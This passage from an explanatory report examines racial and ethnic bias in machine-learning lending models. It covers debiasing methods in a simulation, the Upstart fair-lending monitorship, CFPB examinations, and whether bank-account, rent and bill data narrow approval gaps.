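| Model without ethnicity | 0.784 | 17.3% | 6.4% |
| Average of the predictions for each ethnicity | 0.785 | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| More favourable of the two predictions | 0.785 | 13.6% | 6.7% |
| Penalty for linking denials to ethnicity | 0.704 | 10.9% | 6.9% |

Leaving ethnicity out of the model removed little of the bias, because the model could reproduce most of it from ordinary mortgage data in which the most precise location was the county. This is strong evidence that a flexible model can find proxies in a standard file when they improve its predictions. Proxies were unusually useful here, however, because the added bias was far larger than the difference between the groups in the real decisions.

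Averaging the predictions adapts Pope and Sydnor's correction to a model with no single weight on ethnicity. It cut the Hispanic denial rate by nearly 4 percentage points without reducing accuracy. Because Hispanic applicants made up only 7.2% of the sample, the AUC rose only from 0.784 to 0.785, so a developer comparing the two models by AUC would have seen almost no difference.

The penalty brought the Hispanic denial rate closest to the actual one, so an auditor looking only at disparities would have chosen it. But it did so by making the model's predictions less accurate for everyone. Among non-Hispanic applicants, it denied more of those whom lenders had approved than any other method did, and it correctly denied the fewest of those whom lenders had denied. Tenev chose the penalty's strength somewhat arbitrarily, and a weaker penalty would have reduced accuracy less.

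Tenev then targeted the bias at places, assigning the altered denials to everyone in the census tracts with the highest Hispanic shares, as a lender practising redlining might have done. Taking the more favourable of the two ethnic predictions now left two-thirds of the added denials of Hispanic applicants in place, because applicants of every ethnicity in those tracts had been denied and neither prediction was favourable. Averaging over counties as well as ethnicity worked much better. But a lender would do that only if it already suspected geographical bias, and it would lose any legitimate information about risk that the county provides.

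All of these models imitated loan officers' decisions, whereas most credit models predict default. The methods might perform differently when the proxy effect comes from real differences in repayment. In that case, removing the effect reduces accuracy, as in the savings example.

### The Upstart monitorship

Researchers rarely see inside a working lender's model. The main exception is Upstart, which uses machine learning and unusual data, including applicants' education, to approve and price personal loans for banks and investors. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged graduates of colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. That December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), a civil-rights organisation, to appoint the law firm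 Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The monitor was to test the model for disparities and look for less discriminatory alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness", a condition that caused much of the later trouble.

Upstart had already switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admissions test scores to grouping them by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes for what it called minority-serving institutions, those where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group. Suppose graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above the average for its type, so the model treats it like a college outside this group whose graduates earn $55,000.

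This adjustment removes the whole average difference between the two types of college, including any part that predicts repayment for reasons unrelated to race, so it removes more than a proxy effect. Upstart doesn't need to know the applicant's race because the adjustment uses only the college's racial make-up. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the last of the monitor's four reports, describes the adjustment but gives no figure for its effect on approvals.

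#### Proxies and disparities

The monitor looked for "close proxies", which it defined as variables that predict the outcome solely or largely because they correlate with a protected characteristic. It found no sign that any single variable was a close proxy for race, national origin or sex. Some variables were good at identifying people aged 62 or over, but that did not seem to be the reason they predicted repayment. Upstart nonetheless agreed to cap more of its time-related variables so they would reveal less about age.

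This is one of the few tests of a commercial model for proxies, but it would miss a good deal of proxy effect. Low savings would pass the monitor's test easily, although a quarter of their weight in the savings example is proxy effect. The monitor tested variables one at a time, and acknowledges that this can miss combinations. The finding therefore rules out a variable like the shop in the first section, but not triangulation.

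Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports that the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants, which is their approval rate divided by that of white applicants, was below 0.90 in early 2021, late 2021 and early 2022. The monitor treated a ratio under 0.90 as a disparity large enough to matter, a stricter standard than the usual 0.80. Hispanic applicants were approved slightly more often than white applicants in early 2021 and slightly less often in early 2022, but their ratio never fell below 0.90. Some groups also paid higher interest rates, though the differences were too small to meet the monitor's threshold.

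Relman Colfax, the monitor, had explained in an earlier report that the comparison did not adjust for creditworthiness. It omitted the adjustment on purpose, because even a legitimate criterion may have a fairer substitute, so the figures can't show whether Upstart treated equally risky applicants alike. Upstart called the gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says its improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

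#### The dispute over accuracy

The dispute over the monitor's alternative model came down to how to compare its accuracy with the existing model's.

Suppose the existing model scores 80 for accuracy, plus or minus 2, and the alternative scores 79 on the same loans. The monitor would accept the alternative, because 79 lies between 78 and 82. Upstart compared the two models directly, which gives a more precise estimate of the difference, perhaps 1 point plus or minus 0.4, and by that method the alternative is definitely less accurate.

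Upstart was right about the statistics. The monitor replied, also correctly, that a difference can be real and still be too small to matter to a business, but a margin that depends on the size of the test sample is a poor measure of what matters. The monitor tried to estimate the effect on the business, with mixed results. The alternative would probably have increased Upstart's own income, but it would also have affected the banks and investors that supply the money. Upstart said that they are very sensitive to accuracy and that it could lose their business.

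Upstart's model predicts both default and early repayment, because a borrower who repays early pays less interest. In its final report, the monitor found the alternative model "essentially indistinguishable" from the existing one at predicting default alone. The difference in accuracy between the two models therefore had little to do with whether borrowers could repay their loans. A court might still accept predicting early repayment as a business need, but the usual argument that accurate models protect borrowers from loans they can't afford would not apply.

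Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations. It tests every update for disparities and searches for alternatives when a ratio falls below 0.90. It also developed its own method, based on adversarial debiasing, which it said could bring substantial improvements, though the monitor did not verify this. Citing the cost of running the method, Upstart planned to use it for disparities only when the ratio fell below 0.80, and to use older search methods between 0.80 and 0.90.

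Black and colleagues cite the monitorship as evidence that comparable models with smaller disparities exist in practice. A fairly limited search did turn up a candidate, but Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was finished, and no borrower received a loan because of the candidate. The monitor also never checked whether the candidate predicted risk less accurately for some groups than for others. In the monitor's experience, fairer alternatives commonly score somewhat worse because developers have tuned the existing model to do well on the measure used for the comparison. A lender that accepts no loss in performance will therefore rarely find an alternative it is willing to use.

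### Federal examinations

CFPB examiners could inspect many lenders' models in confidence. Under terms from 2020, the CFPB also required Upstart to test its model's accuracy and adverse impact by group and to research less discriminatory alternatives.

In January 2025 the CFPB published findings from its examinations of credit-card and car lenders. Its examiners had used freely available debiasing software on card lenders' scoring models, and they reported possible alternatives that appeared to reduce racial disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. This supports the FinRegLab results with evidence from models that lenders were using. But the bureau doesn't name the lenders in such reports, so outsiders can't check how much accuracy the alternatives lost. Regulation B no longer covers disparate impact, so the CFPB is unlikely to publish more findings of this kind in the near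 future.

### Bank accounts, rent and other new data

Every method so far rearranges information the lender already has. New data can show that a particular applicant is safer than the old file indicated, which debiasing can't do. In Blattner and Nelson's simulations, equally precise scores raised minority approvals by 8 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of the potential gain.

Bank-account records are the most promising source of additional data. They show when wages arrive, how low the balance falls before payday and whether the account holder pays rent on time, and they exist for many people with thin credit files. In a 2019 study of six lenders that used such data, FinRegLab found that the records helped predict repayment among borrowers with similar conventional credit scores. Unusually, the study also tested whether the data acted as a proxy for race. The data predicted repayment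 about equally well within different racial groups, and their predictive value did not appear to come from standing in for race. However, the study covered only borrowers the lenders had chosen, and FinRegLab had to estimate their race.

That finding fits Lam's view that bank transactions, rent and utility bills measure creditworthiness itself, and so don't need the correction Lam proposes for postcodes and education. This view does not always hold, because a variable can measure creditworthiness and still have a proxy effect, as low savings do. A full transaction history also shows where someone shops, worships and sends money, so it could reveal race far more accurately than a credit file does. A lender that reduced the history to income, balances and regular bills would keep most of the information relevant to repayment and discard many of the clues to race.

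Data that predict well within every group don't necessarily narrow the gap between groups. In 2019 the CFPB published Upstart's own comparison of its model with a hypothetical conventional one. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants and charged interest rates that were 16% lower on average. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. If the conventional model had an adverse impact ratio of 0.80, increases in that range would leave the ratio between 0.76 and 0.84. Many more Black applicants would get loans, but the disparity would be about the same. The two models also differed in both algorithm and data, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the data.

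Counting rent payments has a better chance of narrowing the gap, because Black households are more likely to rent and credit files usually omit rent. Fannie Mae began including regular rent payments in its automated underwriting in 2021. In a sample of applicants who had not recently owned a home and had not received a favourable recommendation, it estimated that 17% could have received one if the system had considered their rent. It did not break this figure down by race.

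Fannie Mae counts rent only in an applicant's favour. Bakker and colleagues found that unpaid phone and utility bills are common among young Black adults. If lenders received full records of rent and household bills, people who always pay would look safer and people who sometimes miss a payment would look riskier. The average gap between racial groups could widen even though the data helped many Black applicants. Counting only good records avoids this, but the lender can no longer distinguish a tenant who pays late from one whose landlord doesn't report, so it learns less about both.

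Other kinds of data look much more like the shop in the first section. Lam mentions studies linking default to using an anonymous email address, buying cigarettes or processed meat, and writing words such as "please" and "promise" in a loan application. Each may improve a prediction, but it is hard to say why people who buy processed meat would miss more payments, unless they are also more likely to be short of money or to belong to a group whose members more often are. A lender could safely use such a variable only after testing whether it still predicts default within each racial group.

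### Who repays after the model changes

Very few of these results are about proxy effects. Tenev measured one by construction, the Upstart monitor tested variables one at a time, and FinRegLab checked bank-account data in 2019. The FinRegLab model tests, Alcarva's study and the search for an alternative at Upstart measured only disparities. Nobody has yet estimated how much of the racial gap in a working lender's model was proxy effect and shown that a particular method removed only that part.

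There is even less evidence on repayment. Researchers usually judge a fairer model on old loans, or on applicants whose later debts they can see. But the lender has no repayment records for the people who matter most, those the old model would have rejected and the new one approves. If they default more often than predicted, the loss of accuracy is larger than the studies suggest, and some of the people the new model was meant to help end up with damaged credit. A lower default rate than predicted would mean the old model was rejecting good customers.

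A lender could test the new model's predictions by approving a random sample of the applicants on whom the two models disagree and following them for about 18 months. If the new model predicts that 20% of them will default, only about 530 loans would give the lender an 80% chance of detecting a true default rate of 25%.
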